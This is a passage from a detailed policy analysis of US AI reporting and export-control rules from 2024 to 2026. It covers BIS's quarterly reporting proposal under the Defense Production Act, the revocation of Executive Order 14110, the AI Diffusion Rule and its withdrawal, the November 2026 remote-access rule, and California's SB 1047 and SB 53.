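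The rule defined training to include fine-tuning but did not say when several stages of training made up one run. A developer might use $8 \times 10^{25}$ operations for the main stage and $4 \times 10^{25}$ for later reinforcement learning, in which the model improves through feedback on its outputs. The developer would report a run of $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ operations if the stages counted as one run, but would report neither if they counted as two. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* called the definition of a training run unclear and asked BIS to list activities that did not count.

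BIS also confused readers about which thresholds it was proposing. It wrote in the notice that it had "included" the order's conditions and was seeking comments on updated ones, but the regulation contained only the updated ones. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, based one of its proposals on the older cluster definition.

### What BIS would have asked

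The questions had to cover the three subjects that Biden's order set for developers: current and planned training and its security, the ownership and protection of model weights, and the results of red-team tests. Under a fourth subject, other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security, BIS could ask about nearly anything connected with AI safety. As under the order, a company had to report the tests it had run, but the rule set no minimum amount of testing.

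BIS wrote all four subjects for model developers. The order had required cluster owners to report the location and total computing power of each cluster, but BIS left both out of its list. BIS could still have asked for them, because the list was not exhaustive.

Companies that refused to answer the survey faced a maximum fine of $10,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). If a company failed to report, the government could also compel it to produce information or prosecute it, according to a legal summary republished by Mondaq. Under the cloud customer rule, the penalty for one missing report could have reached hundreds of millions of dollars. A $10,000 fine would be negligible for a frontier developer, but the developer would probably want to avoid a subpoena or a criminal case.

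### How often to report

BIS estimated that reporting would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) divided this by 15 companies and called the result, 333 hours each, BIS's maximum. It is the minimum average if no more than 15 companies report, because five companies would average 1,000 hours each. BIS did not explain how it reached the total.

The Chamber, CCIA and SIIA all thought the 333-hour estimate was too low. The Chamber's members expected to involve lawyers and the staff who ran their computing infrastructure, built and tested their models, and forecast their customers' computing needs. The Chamber wanted annual reports, while CCIA and SIIA would have accepted reports every six months. CCIA also wanted 60 days to answer BIS's questions instead of 30.

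The associations were probably right about the hours, but the cost was still small compared with the cost of training. At the $157 an hour that BIS had allowed for a lawyer in the cloud customer rule, 333 hours would cost about $52,000. Ten times as many hours would cost about $520,000, less than 1 percent of the $69 million that Anthropic's Jack Clark had estimated for $10^{26}$ operations. In its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that favored regulation, supported quarterly reports and also judged compliance costs to be minimal compared with the cost of training.

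Annual reports with a six-month forecast would have left half of each year uncovered. A company filing every April 15 would have listed its plans up to October 15, and BIS would have heard about runs planned for the other half of the year only afterwards. Six months was the longest filing interval that avoided this gap, and the Chamber did not suggest a longer forecast to match its longer interval.

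Several AI safety organizations thought quarterly reports could come too late. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024) suggested that companies report important unexpected developments immediately and that BIS adjust the schedule to the typical length of large training runs. Palisade Research proposed that companies report within five days any major improvement in capability with imminent implications for national defense.

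The Future of Life Institute's submission, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), proposed giving companies a week to report any dual-use capability that nobody would reasonably have expected from the activities they had already reported. This is sensible but hard to enforce, because a company decides what it expected and could avoid these reports by predicting almost every capability in its quarterly notice.

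The trade associations also couldn't tell whether a company had to describe a model or cluster again each quarter while it remained in use. BIS could easily have settled this. CCIA suggested that the company only confirm that the model or cluster was still operating and that nothing had changed. This would have removed much of the repeated work without delaying reports of new training runs.

### Keeping the answers safe

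A spy who obtained a complete set of answers would have learned which companies held the most advanced models and how they protected the weights. The proposed reporting process would have begun with an email, although BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on storing it.

SIIA particularly objected to emailing an encrypted attachment and then sending the password in a separate email, since anyone who broke into the inbox would have both. It preferred something like the secure website through which software suppliers already submitted security statements to the US cybersecurity agency. The Center for AI Policy, which disagreed with SIIA about how often companies should report, also wanted a safer method and recommended an encrypted file-sharing service.

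The DPA already prohibited disclosing the answers unless the president determined that withholding them was "contrary to the national defense." The Chamber, CCIA and SIIA still wanted BIS to confirm that nobody could obtain them under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. They had good reason to ask for this in writing, and BIS could easily have provided it.

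Mozilla wanted more openness and suggested that BIS ask what data a company had used for training and how the model performed in tests for bias and security flaws, then make some of this information available to inform later policy. It also asked BIS to share what it learned about cyber threats with AI companies and open-source developers. BIS could have shared general warnings without revealing who had reported what, but publishing test results by company would have been much harder to reconcile with the DPA.

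### Checking what companies reported

The proposed rule relied on developers' own accounts of their models. The Future of Life Institute and Palisade both wanted a confidential channel for employees to tell BIS if their employer's report was misleading or incomplete. Palisade wanted companies to confirm that they had told staff about this channel and that their nondisclosure agreements did not prevent anyone from using it. It also wanted BIS staff to interview employees from several teams every quarter.

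Section 705 already allows the government to inspect records and take sworn testimony, so BIS could probably have conducted such interviews without a new law. It is less clear whether the section lets BIS forbid employers from retaliating against people who come forward. Palisade recognized that BIS might not be able to do this but thought an anonymous channel would still be worth having.

Chaudhry asked for more detail about the tests. Companies would describe each evaluator's expertise, experience and financial ties, without giving names, and submit raw results instead of only averages, including odd results that testers had discarded. An average can hide the one successful attempt in a thousand to get instructions for a biological weapon, and a test by people who know little biology can make a model look safer than it is. These reports would have put a large amount of extremely dangerous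 material in BIS's hands. SIIA had also warned that BIS could receive more data than it could use.

Palisade wanted a short supplementary summary that officials without technical training could understand. It also proposed that companies forecast when they or their competitors would develop particular dangerous capabilities. Such forecasts might have been more useful than plans for individual runs, since defenses against a new kind of cyberattack can take longer than six months to prepare.

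The Future of Life Institute's most ambitious proposal was a registry of large collections of AI chips in the United States. Chipmakers would report large sales and the identity of the buyers, data centers would report the type and number of their chips, and developers would report which hardware they had trained on. Cloud providers would also check the identity of American customers who used a lot of computing power. BIS could then have compared these reports. For example, it would have noticed if a developer had bought 100,000 chips and a data center had installed them, but the developer had reported no cluster.

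Chaudhry defined a large collection of chips by the order's cluster threshold. That would have left out a cluster of 30,000 H100s, measured at 16-bit speed, even though it could reach $10^{26}$ operations in about 96 days. A registry meant to catch unreported training runs would have needed a lower limit. Chaudhry also suggested that BIS plan for chips that could confirm their own location and record unusual use. That would have gone well beyond BIS's proposal to send questions to companies that had identified themselves.

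### Open-source projects and the choice of threshold

Supporters of open-source AI raised the other large group of concerns about the rule. Mozilla gave the example of an American programmer who contributes to a large project in their spare time. The programmer may not know who started the project or what is planned next, and has no control over it. If the project trains a model above the threshold, it is unclear whether the programmer has to report anything. Hugging Face (2024), which hosts AI models and data for others to download, also filed comments.

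The proposed rule did not make clear who would be responsible for reporting, since it applied to individuals and to "any other organized group of persons." It could reasonably have made whoever ran or paid for the training responsible, because someone has to provide tens of millions of dollars' worth of computing even when thousands of volunteers contribute to a project.

The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) raised a similar objection about weights, which may have no clear owner in a collaborative project. The center, part of the think tank ITIF, accepted that reports could help the government understand the industry, but it wanted BIS to base the reporting requirement on a model's performance instead of its training compute, because a small model can be more dangerous than a large one.

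But a company can't test a model it hasn't trained, so BIS would have lost its advance notice. The Center for AI Policy supported using compute as a temporary threshold that BIS would revise. Mozilla wanted a review at least every six months, mainly to keep the rule from gradually spreading beyond the largest developers.

### BIS's case under the Defense Production Act

The legal dispute was about how far the government could use the Defense Production Act to ask about the safety of commercial AI models. Section 705 of the Act lets the president use regulations, subpoenas or other means to obtain information from "any person" as may be necessary or appropriate, "in his discretion", to administer or enforce the Act. This power specifically covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

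BIS said military suppliers use AI in products such as aircraft, tanks, missile launchers, satellites, radar and cybersecurity software. Dual-use foundation models could improve these products, and other countries were trying to build such models into their own defenses. It concluded that the government needed to know which American companies were developing the models and whether it should support more development.

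BIS next argued that the armed forces can't depend on a model that behaves unpredictably where an accident could kill someone, or one that an enemy can disable or manipulate. It wanted test results and security details so that it could judge which models were fit for defense products. Finally, BIS said it needed to know about any dangerous abilities that developers had found, because the defense industry had to prepare for enemies or terrorists who used these models.

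The first part of this argument is strong. If the government may study the supply of machine tools because weapons factories need them, it may presumably study the supply of AI models for the same reason. The argument also covers the security of model weights, because a stolen model could help a foreign military.

The link is weaker for some of the safety tests. For example, testing whether a chatbot helps an amateur make a pathogen reveals little about whether the army can buy enough software. To justify asking about such tests, BIS needed the argument about preparing for hostile use, which has few obvious limits. The same argument could cover trucks, fertilizer and encrypted messaging, since terrorists can misuse them all and the defense industry might want to prepare for that.

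BIS's evidence was also thin in places. The products it cited, such as software that flies a jet or cleans up a sensor signal, were examples of AI in general, and it wrote only that foundation models "could" improve such products.

### Objections and replies

The main objection is that section 705 exists to help the government carry out the rest of the Act, whose main programs prioritize defense orders and fund new production. A permanent requirement to report safety tests looks more like product regulation. BIS's description of its surveys supports this objection. The surveys mostly cover topics such as staff, suppliers and output, with a few questions specific to each industry, whereas most of the AI questions were about safety and security. BIS also proposed to repeat the AI questions every quarter with no end date.

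This dispute was part of a longer disagreement about the Act. Some members of Congress had opposed Biden's use of its production funds for clean energy, according to the Congressional Research Service. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have repeatedly stretched the meaning of national defense to subsidize favored industries. The power to require reports is separate from the power to subsidize, but a broad definition of national defense expands both.

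Defenders of the reports can reply that Congress wrote the statute broadly. It refers to the president's discretion, applies to any person and does not limit industry studies to companies that sell to the military. It also states that the international competitiveness of American industry affects its ability to support the national defense. And the proposed rule would only have required companies to answer BIS's questions. The law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2024) told its clients that the rule did not itself restrict AI development, though the information could lead to further regulation. Critics saw that possibility as a reason to want clearer authority from the start.

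BIS also left out what may have been its best argument, that the Act's definition of national defense includes critical infrastructure. In the notice, it quoted the first part of the definition, which covers military and energy production, homeland security and space, among other things. It omitted the next sentence, which adds emergency preparedness and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. That sentence would support questions about whether a model can break into power stations or hospitals, and BIS would not have to tie those questions to the needs of weapons manufacturers. The Center for AI Policy noticed the omission and asked BIS to mention critical infrastructure in the final rule.

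A court would have had to decide what these words allowed BIS to require. In June 2024, the Supreme Court had ended judges' deference to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws, so BIS could not have relied on judges to accept its interpretation. The phrase "in his discretion" would still have helped the government, because judges may respect discretion that Congress has expressly granted. The requirements to report development plans, clusters and security looked fairly likely to survive a challenge. The requirement to report test results was more vulnerable, especially where the tests concerned dangers with no close connection to defense supplies.

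CCIA had argued in the spring that the cloud customer rule exceeded Commerce's powers, but in October none of CCIA, the Chamber and SIIA challenged BIS's authority under the DPA. SIIA came closest when it asked BIS to collect only records "narrowly tailored" to its stated national defense concerns.

The Center for AI Policy urged Congress to authorize the reports explicitly. A statute would have ended most of the dispute and kept the reports mandatory after January 2025, when Trump revoked the order that required them.

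### Whether section 705 is still in force

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it, and Congress let those provisions lapse on September 30, 2025. Section 705 is not among the few permanent provisions listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), so the government lost its power to require these reports until Congress renewed the Act in November. The Act had lapsed before, for example from October 1990 to August 1991, according to the Congressional Research Service.

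That renewal ran to January 30, 2026. In December 2025, Congress extended the Act to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A temporary spending law then extended it again. A draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) contains a section extending the DPA, and neighboring sections extend other programs to December 11, 2026. The president signed the law in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Section 705 is therefore probably in force in early December 2026, but only until December 11 unless Congress acts again.

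BIS still uses industry surveys. In November 2026, BIS and the Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing organizations, Newsroom America reported. The survey is meant to find out what is holding back additive manufacturing, or 3D printing, in the defense industry. That subject is much closer to BIS's traditional work than whether a language model can copy itself.

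In April 2026, the House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill to renew the Act until September 30, 2031. As of mid-August, nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. Under the House bill, the maximum fine for refusing to provide information would rise from $10,000 to $100,000, and the fine for unlawfully disclosing it would rise by the same amount. The bill would also set up a subcommittee to study how emerging technologies, including AI, affect national defense.

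The provisions of the bill that the Congressional Research Service summarizes do not mention reports on AI training, but they would add preparing for public health emergencies to the definition of national defense. That would give a future administration a better argument for requiring companies to report the results of testing AI models for biological weapons risks, which was among the hardest requirements to justify under the Act in 2024.

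## 2025: revocation, what survived it and a licensing rule withdrawn after four months

At the end of 2024, BIS still planned to finish both rules. The Unified Agenda, the government's regular list of planned regulations, put them at the "final rule stage," according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024). The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported that an earlier edition had scheduled the final cloud customer rule for December 2024. BIS missed that date, and Biden left office on January 20, 2025.

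### Executive Order 14148

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. He did so through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), which cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. Its introduction criticizes diversity programs, border policy and climate policy but does not mention AI.

The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's AI order, saying it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. On January 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made American dominance in AI the government's policy and called for an action plan. It also told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

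These reasons fit Biden's order as a whole better than they fit its reporting provisions. The order also covered civil rights, workers and consumer protection, which were more obvious targets for a complaint about left-wing ideas. As for innovation, the only AI reporting companies are publicly known to have done under the order by January 2025 was one survey, and BIS thought at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for quarterly reports. Critics had better grounds to worry about what the reports might lead to.

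The case for keeping the reports was the same as in 2024, when the Center for AI Policy and other supporters argued that without a mandate, the government would depend on whatever developers chose to disclose. Congress had not acted on the center's request to authorize the reports by statute, so a new president could end the mandate by signing an order.

### What fell and what stood

Trump did not revoke Executive Order 13984, which he issued in 2021 to require identity checks on foreign cloud customers. In March 2025, he wrote to the Speaker of the House that the 2015 emergency on which the order is based "remains in effect." The 2021 order also doesn't depend on Biden's for its definitions. Biden's order takes its definitions of a foreign person and a US cloud provider from the 2021 order (AGORA, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, 2023).

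Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed in January 2021 and which gave Commerce 180 days to propose rules, is probably still in force in December 2026. It relies on a national emergency that the president has to renew every year, and there is no sign that the emergency has lapsed or that Trump has since revoked the order.

The revocation affected the parts of the two proposals differently.

| Part of the 2024 proposals | Who ordered it | Legal power | Position after January 20, 2025 |
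|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on cloud providers' foreign customers | Trump, 2021 | IEEPA | Order still in force |
| Identity checks by foreign resellers | Biden, 2023 | IEEPA | Order gone, along with its delegation of power to Commerce |
| Cloud providers' reports on foreign customers' training | Biden, 2023 | IEEPA | Order gone, along with its delegation of power to Commerce |
| Quarterly reports by developers and cluster owners | Biden, 2023 | DPA | Order gone, but Commerce kept the power |

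Section 7.308 of the cloud customer rule no longer had a basis without Biden's delegation of the president's powers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Only a new presidential order or a statute could have provided a new one.

The quarterly reports had a firmer legal basis. Commerce's power to survey industry under the Defense Production Act (DPA) came through a 2012 order that Trump left in place, and the revoking order, by its terms, does not impair authority granted to an agency by law. Commerce no longer had to require the reports but could still have done so, except while the DPA had lapsed in the fall of 2025.

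BIS could also have finalized the identity-check rules and dropped section 7.308. Many commenters had asked it to separate the hacking rules from the AI rules, and the revocation had separated their legal bases.

### Whether BIS withdrew the proposals

BIS seems to have done none of this. The spring 2025 agenda came out that September, more than seven months after the revocation, and still had the quarterly reporting rule (number 0694-AJ55) at the final rule stage, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). The cloud customer rule (0694-AJ35) was missing from the same list.

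That list left out "long-term actions," rules on which an agency expects to do nothing for at least 12 months, so BIS may have moved the cloud customer rule into that category rather than withdrawn it. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg named two rules that Commerce had withdrawn since the previous edition, and neither was one of the AI proposals.

Neither proposal appears in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary of the 2026 agenda, which covers pending, long-term, completed and withdrawn rules. This is weak evidence that BIS withdrew them, because the summary is selective. The agenda can also be incomplete. The Regulatory Information Service Center's *Introduction to the Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026) explains that agencies need not list rules on military or foreign affairs and don't have to follow the plans they do list.

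As of December 2026, BIS has most likely not finalized, revived or formally withdrawn either proposal. Unless BIS finalizes them, the proposals do not require cloud providers to identify foreign customers or report training runs.

It is harder to tell what happened to the January 2024 survey. No second survey of AI developers is publicly known, but the answers are confidential, so a company could have kept answering BIS's questions without outsiders knowing.

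### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week, the Biden administration issued a much stronger rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required licenses to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world and to export the weights of the most advanced models. BIS issued it as an "interim final rule," which export control law allows to take effect before the agency collects comments. BIS could therefore impose a worldwide licensing scheme in one step, although it had failed to finish its reporting rules in a year.

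The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, and appeared in the Federal Register two days later. Companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it and until January 15, 2026, for the rest. BIS wanted to keep advanced AI away from malicious actors while still supplying countries and companies that accepted its security conditions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

The rule measured chips by "total processing performance," or TPP. This is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. For an H100,

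$$990 \times 16 = 1{,}980 \times 8 = 15{,}840.$$

The result is the same at 16-bit and 8-bit precision, so TPP avoids the ambiguity in Executive Order 14110's cluster threshold.

How many chips a country could buy depended on which of three groups it was in.

| Group | Examples | Treatment of chip exports |
|---|---|---|
| 18 close allies | Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, Taiwan | No limit on numbers for companies based there |
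| Most other countries | India, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland | License required, with approval likely until the country reached its limit |
| Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | China, Russia, Iran | Applications normally refused |

Each country in the middle group was limited to 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A government could double this limit by signing a security agreement with the United States. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer per year, needed no license and did not count toward the limit.

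A cluster of 50,000 H100s can perform $10^{26}$ operations in about two months, so a country in the middle group could still have trained a model above the threshold in Biden's 2023 order if one buyer got nearly all of the country's allowance. The limit would have been a bigger obstacle to keeping up with the leading American developers, who were building clusters of 100,000 chips or more.

### Approved data-center operators

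A company could build larger data centers abroad if BIS approved it as a "validated end user." It could then import chips without a separate license for each shipment. In return, it had to meet security standards, report to BIS on the chips it held and accept inspections.

Companies based in the United States or one of the 18 allies could apply for universal status, which covered data centers in any country outside the embargoed group. They had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in the United States and the allied countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-group country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American cloud provider with the equivalent of a million H100s would have needed at least 500,000 in the United States and could have put no more than 70,000 in India.

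Other companies could apply for national status, country by country, unless they were based in an embargoed country. With that status, each could buy the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s over two years, more than six times the ordinary limit for a whole country.

BIS would have learned from the regular reports where the largest overseas clusters were and who ran them, and an approved operator that didn't report could have lost its supply of chips. BIS had sought similar information about American companies' clusters through the quarterly reporting rule, but the maximum fine for refusing was $10,000.

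### Model weights and rented training

The rule also required a license to export the weights of a model trained with at least $10^{26}$ operations, the same threshold as in the 2023 order. It exempted models with published weights and unpublished models weaker than the best published one, so the control would have covered fewer models as published ones improved.

The control on weights could have affected cloud providers directly. If an Indonesian company trained a controlled model on rented machines in Virginia and downloaded it to Jakarta, the weights would leave the United States. Under the rule, companies were to treat certain training of controlled models as a warning sign and check whether the weights could go to a destination that required a license. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, describes the rule this way in its legal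 decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026).

Under section 7.308, by contrast, the customer could have taken the model home whatever Commerce thought of the provider's report. The AI Diffusion Rule required a license to send chips abroad before a training run and to send weights abroad after one, but not for the training itself. A developer that trained in the United States on chips already there, and kept the weights there, needed no license.

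### The withdrawal in May 2025

Commerce announced on May 13, 2025, that it would not enforce the licensing rule, four months after the rule took effect and two days before most of its requirements began to apply. According to GAO, Commerce called the policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said it wanted to keep the United States at the forefront of AI. Commerce also said the rule had damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status," according to the research firm Kharon.

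Chip and cloud companies had objected from the start. Nvidia said the rule would weaken American competitiveness without improving security. Oracle also opposed it. Microsoft accepted security standards for data centers but wanted the Trump administration to remove the numerical limits on the middle group, because its members might otherwise turn to Chinese suppliers. The European Commission objected that the rule treated only some EU members as close allies.

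Anthropic supported the rule and in April 2025 asked the government to keep the controls and spend more on enforcement. It also asked for a lower limit on the number of chips that buyers in the middle group could get without a license, because smugglers could split large purchases into small ones.

All of these companies had something to gain. Nvidia sells the chips, Oracle and Microsoft build data centers abroad, and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who would like more computing power. The objection about allies was still strong. Poland is in NATO and shares a single market with Germany, and it is hard to see what security purpose a separate limit for Poland served. Anthropic's concern about smuggling was also reasonable, but it applied much more to Malaysia and Singapore than to Poland. BIS could have moved some countries into the first group and kept the rest of the scheme.

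### What BIS told cloud providers

Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) reports that BIS issued three guidance documents with the announcement. One warned companies about dealing in advanced Chinese chips, and the other two concerned Chinese access to American chips.

The policy statement on AI training is the document most relevant to cloud providers. BIS warned that training models for companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo could help those countries' military intelligence or weapons programs. It described three situations in which a company might need a license under existing export controls:

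- It exports chips to a foreign cloud provider and knows that the provider will use them to train a model for such a customer, for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.
- A company that already has the chips abroad starts using them for that purpose.
- An American person or company supports such training in some other way, even without exporting anything.

The last situation could cover an American provider renting out machines in Virginia. As in the cloud customer rule, the duty depended on what the company knew or had reason to know.

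But the guidance covered different training runs. If a Chinese retailer rents enough American machines to train a language model with $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations, and the provider has no reason to suspect a military or weapons purpose, the 2025 guidance requires neither a report nor a license. Section 7.308 would have required a report. If a Chinese military intelligence agency trains a small model on 50 chips, the provider may need a license, even though the run is too small to reach any compute threshold.

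The third document listed checks for chip sellers and warning signs, such as a buyer that would not say where its parent company was based or a data center without enough power and cooling for the chips it had ordered. According to Kharon, BIS expected companies to look for hidden Chinese ownership and to verify what customers said about their plans. Providers would have done much of this under the cloud customer rule's identity checks, but BIS now let each company choose its own method and did not ask for a yearly certification.

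### A rule that nobody enforced

The announcement did not repeal the AI Diffusion Rule, which was still in the Code of Federal Regulations a year later. Commerce published two versions of the announcement, and GAO noticed that the department wrote in one that it had "announced" a rescission and in the other that it had "initiated" one.

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO in November 2025 whether Commerce should have sent the announcement to Congress, which can overturn new rules. Commerce replied that it had only begun the repeal process and told its staff how to use their discretion. GAO decided in May 2026 that the rule remained legally in effect, but that a blanket refusal to enforce it was a new rule. Commerce therefore had to submit the refusal to Congress before it could take effect.

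The replacement also took longer than Commerce had hoped, which was to propose a new framework for sharing AI technology with "trusted" partners by August 2025. On February 26, 2026, BIS sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" for White House review, then withdrew it on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that the draft would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world. The administration had therefore considered a new worldwide licensing scheme after abandoning an earlier one, though an official told Bloomberg that discussions of the draft had been preliminary.

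Meanwhile, in January 2026, BIS agreed to consider exports of certain chips to China case by case. But according to the law firm Pillsbury, it still normally refused exports of the same chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. On May 31, BIS confirmed that Chinese-owned companies needed licenses wherever they were located. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), some of them may have bought Nvidia's newest chips without licenses during the previous 18 months, though Trump officials disputed that there had been a gap in the rules.

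In July, BIS relaxed its controls on the United Arab Emirates but allowed only entities it had approved by name to obtain AI chips, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). This resembles the AI Diffusion Rule's system of validated end users, without its worldwide percentage limits.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, in an interim final rule on November 19, 2026, eighteen months after announcing that it would. The interim final rule also created a new license requirement, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes in detail. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang.

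A company now needs a license to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Foreign subsidiaries of such companies count too. The threshold is 12 million TPP, which for H100s is

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}840} \approx 758 \text{ chips}.$$

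A cluster of 758 H100s has less than 2 percent of the chips in the smallest cluster that the 2023 order covered. At 8-bit precision and 40 percent utilization, it could perform about $1.4 \times 10^{25}$ operations in nine months, too few to complete a run of $10^{26}$ operations in any reasonable time. The new threshold therefore covers far more than the largest training runs. It also applies whatever the customer uses the chips for, so a data center doesn't have to work out whether a Chinese customer is training a model or running one to answer users' questions.

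Linked data centers count together, which makes it harder to stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's work among several buildings. The rule also covers changes of use. If a data center in Thailand bought 5,000 H100s for local companies and later rented 800 of them to a Chinese firm's subsidiary, it would need a license. Data centers that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain one.

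BIS also added a license requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because it feared that buyers there would divert them. American-owned companies are exempt if the exporter files reports. All five countries had been in the middle group of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration had rejected. The new rule restores part of that system for these five countries but sets no national limits.

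BIS will accept comments until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up data centers to be important issues, and thinks some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier deployments could be challenged.

To comply, an overseas data center has to find out who owns its large customers, much as the cloud customer rule would have required of American providers and foreign resellers. Chip sellers also have reason to ask, because they break the rule if they ship without a license while knowing about a prohibited use. But the rule applies to exports and to transfers abroad, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes its target as data centers in "third countries." The rule does not appear to cover chips that an American provider buys and installs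 in the United States.

A Chinese company that wants to use 10,000 H100s in Malaysia needs a data center with a US license. It can rent the same number in Virginia without a license, unless the provider has reason to suspect a military or weapons purpose, or another restriction applies to that customer. Congress has considered bills to close this gap.

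## 2025 and 2026: laws, bills and orders that took up parts of the idea

In August 2024, between BIS's two proposals, California's legislature passed a bill with its own customer checks. The governor vetoed it a month later. The state laws that followed kept the federal compute threshold of $10^{26}$ operations but imposed no duties on cloud providers.

### California's SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, took most of its numbers from Biden's order. The bill defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, at a cost of more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It defined a computing cluster as a set of machines with a capacity of at least $10^{20}$ operations per second and networking of over 100 Gbit/s. Unlike the order, the bill didn't require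 the machines to be in a single data center.

The cost test made the threshold harder to apply. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip and 40 percent utilization, a training run of $10^{26}$ operations would have cost about $70 million with 8-bit numbers and $140 million with 16-bit numbers, so only the 16-bit run would have met the bill's $100 million test. Falling chip prices would also have let developers buy more operations for $100 million, so the bill would have covered fewer models over time.

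Section 22604 applied to anyone who operated a cluster. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator had to obtain the customer's identity, payment details, email address, telephone number and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator also had to log the IP address and time of each access, keep its records for seven years, and be able to promptly shut down whatever the customer was using to train or run models. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called these "know your customer" requirements in its analysis of the bill.

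These duties applied to American as well as foreign customers, unlike those in BIS's federal cloud customer rule. They depended on how much computing a customer used, which an operator can measure, rather than on what the provider knew about the customer's plans. BIS's rule used that knowledge test, and commenters spent much of the spring of 2024 arguing about what it meant.

The bill also settled a question Biden's order left open, which was whether the whole cluster counted when a customer rented only part of it. Under SB 1047, a provider that operated a covered cluster had to check any customer whose use was large enough, whatever share of the machines the customer rented.

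But an operator did not have to report anything until the state attorney general asked for its records, so the attorney general would have had to suspect a training run before learning about it. The operator also had to validate a customer's details only if the customer repeatedly used that much computing. A developer could therefore have given a false name and finished one large run before anyone had to check the name. The bill had no rules for resellers, so a reseller that operated no cluster had no duties, and the cluster operator could have satisfied the bill by recording the reseller as its customer.

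The Center for Democracy & Technology's main objection to the federal rule would probably have applied to SB 1047 too. The Stored Communications Act restricts disclosures to state governments as well as federal agencies, and the bill would have let the attorney general obtain records just by requesting them.

An operator faced a penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, and penalties for related violations were capped at $10 million. A developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could owe 10 percent of the cost of its training compute, or at least $10 million.

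Before training, developers also had to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy and send that copy to the attorney general. California would therefore have received some advance notice, although the protocol did not have to give the date or size of the training run. Developers had to be able to shut a model down during training, too.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost, when smaller specialized models could be just as dangerous, and that it did not account for whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He did not object separately to the customer checks.

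### The state laws that passed

Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, exactly a year later. It has been in force since January 2026. It keeps the threshold of $10^{26}$ operations but drops the cost test. It also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total, a point BIS had left unclear in its quarterly reporting rule.

According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, SB 1047 placed obligations on developers, compute providers such as cloud companies, and auditors, while SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place them only on developers. If Anthropic trains a model in an Amazon data center, SB 53 lets California require information about it from Anthropic but not from Amazon. SB 53 does keep SB 1047's plan for a public computing cluster, called CalCompute.

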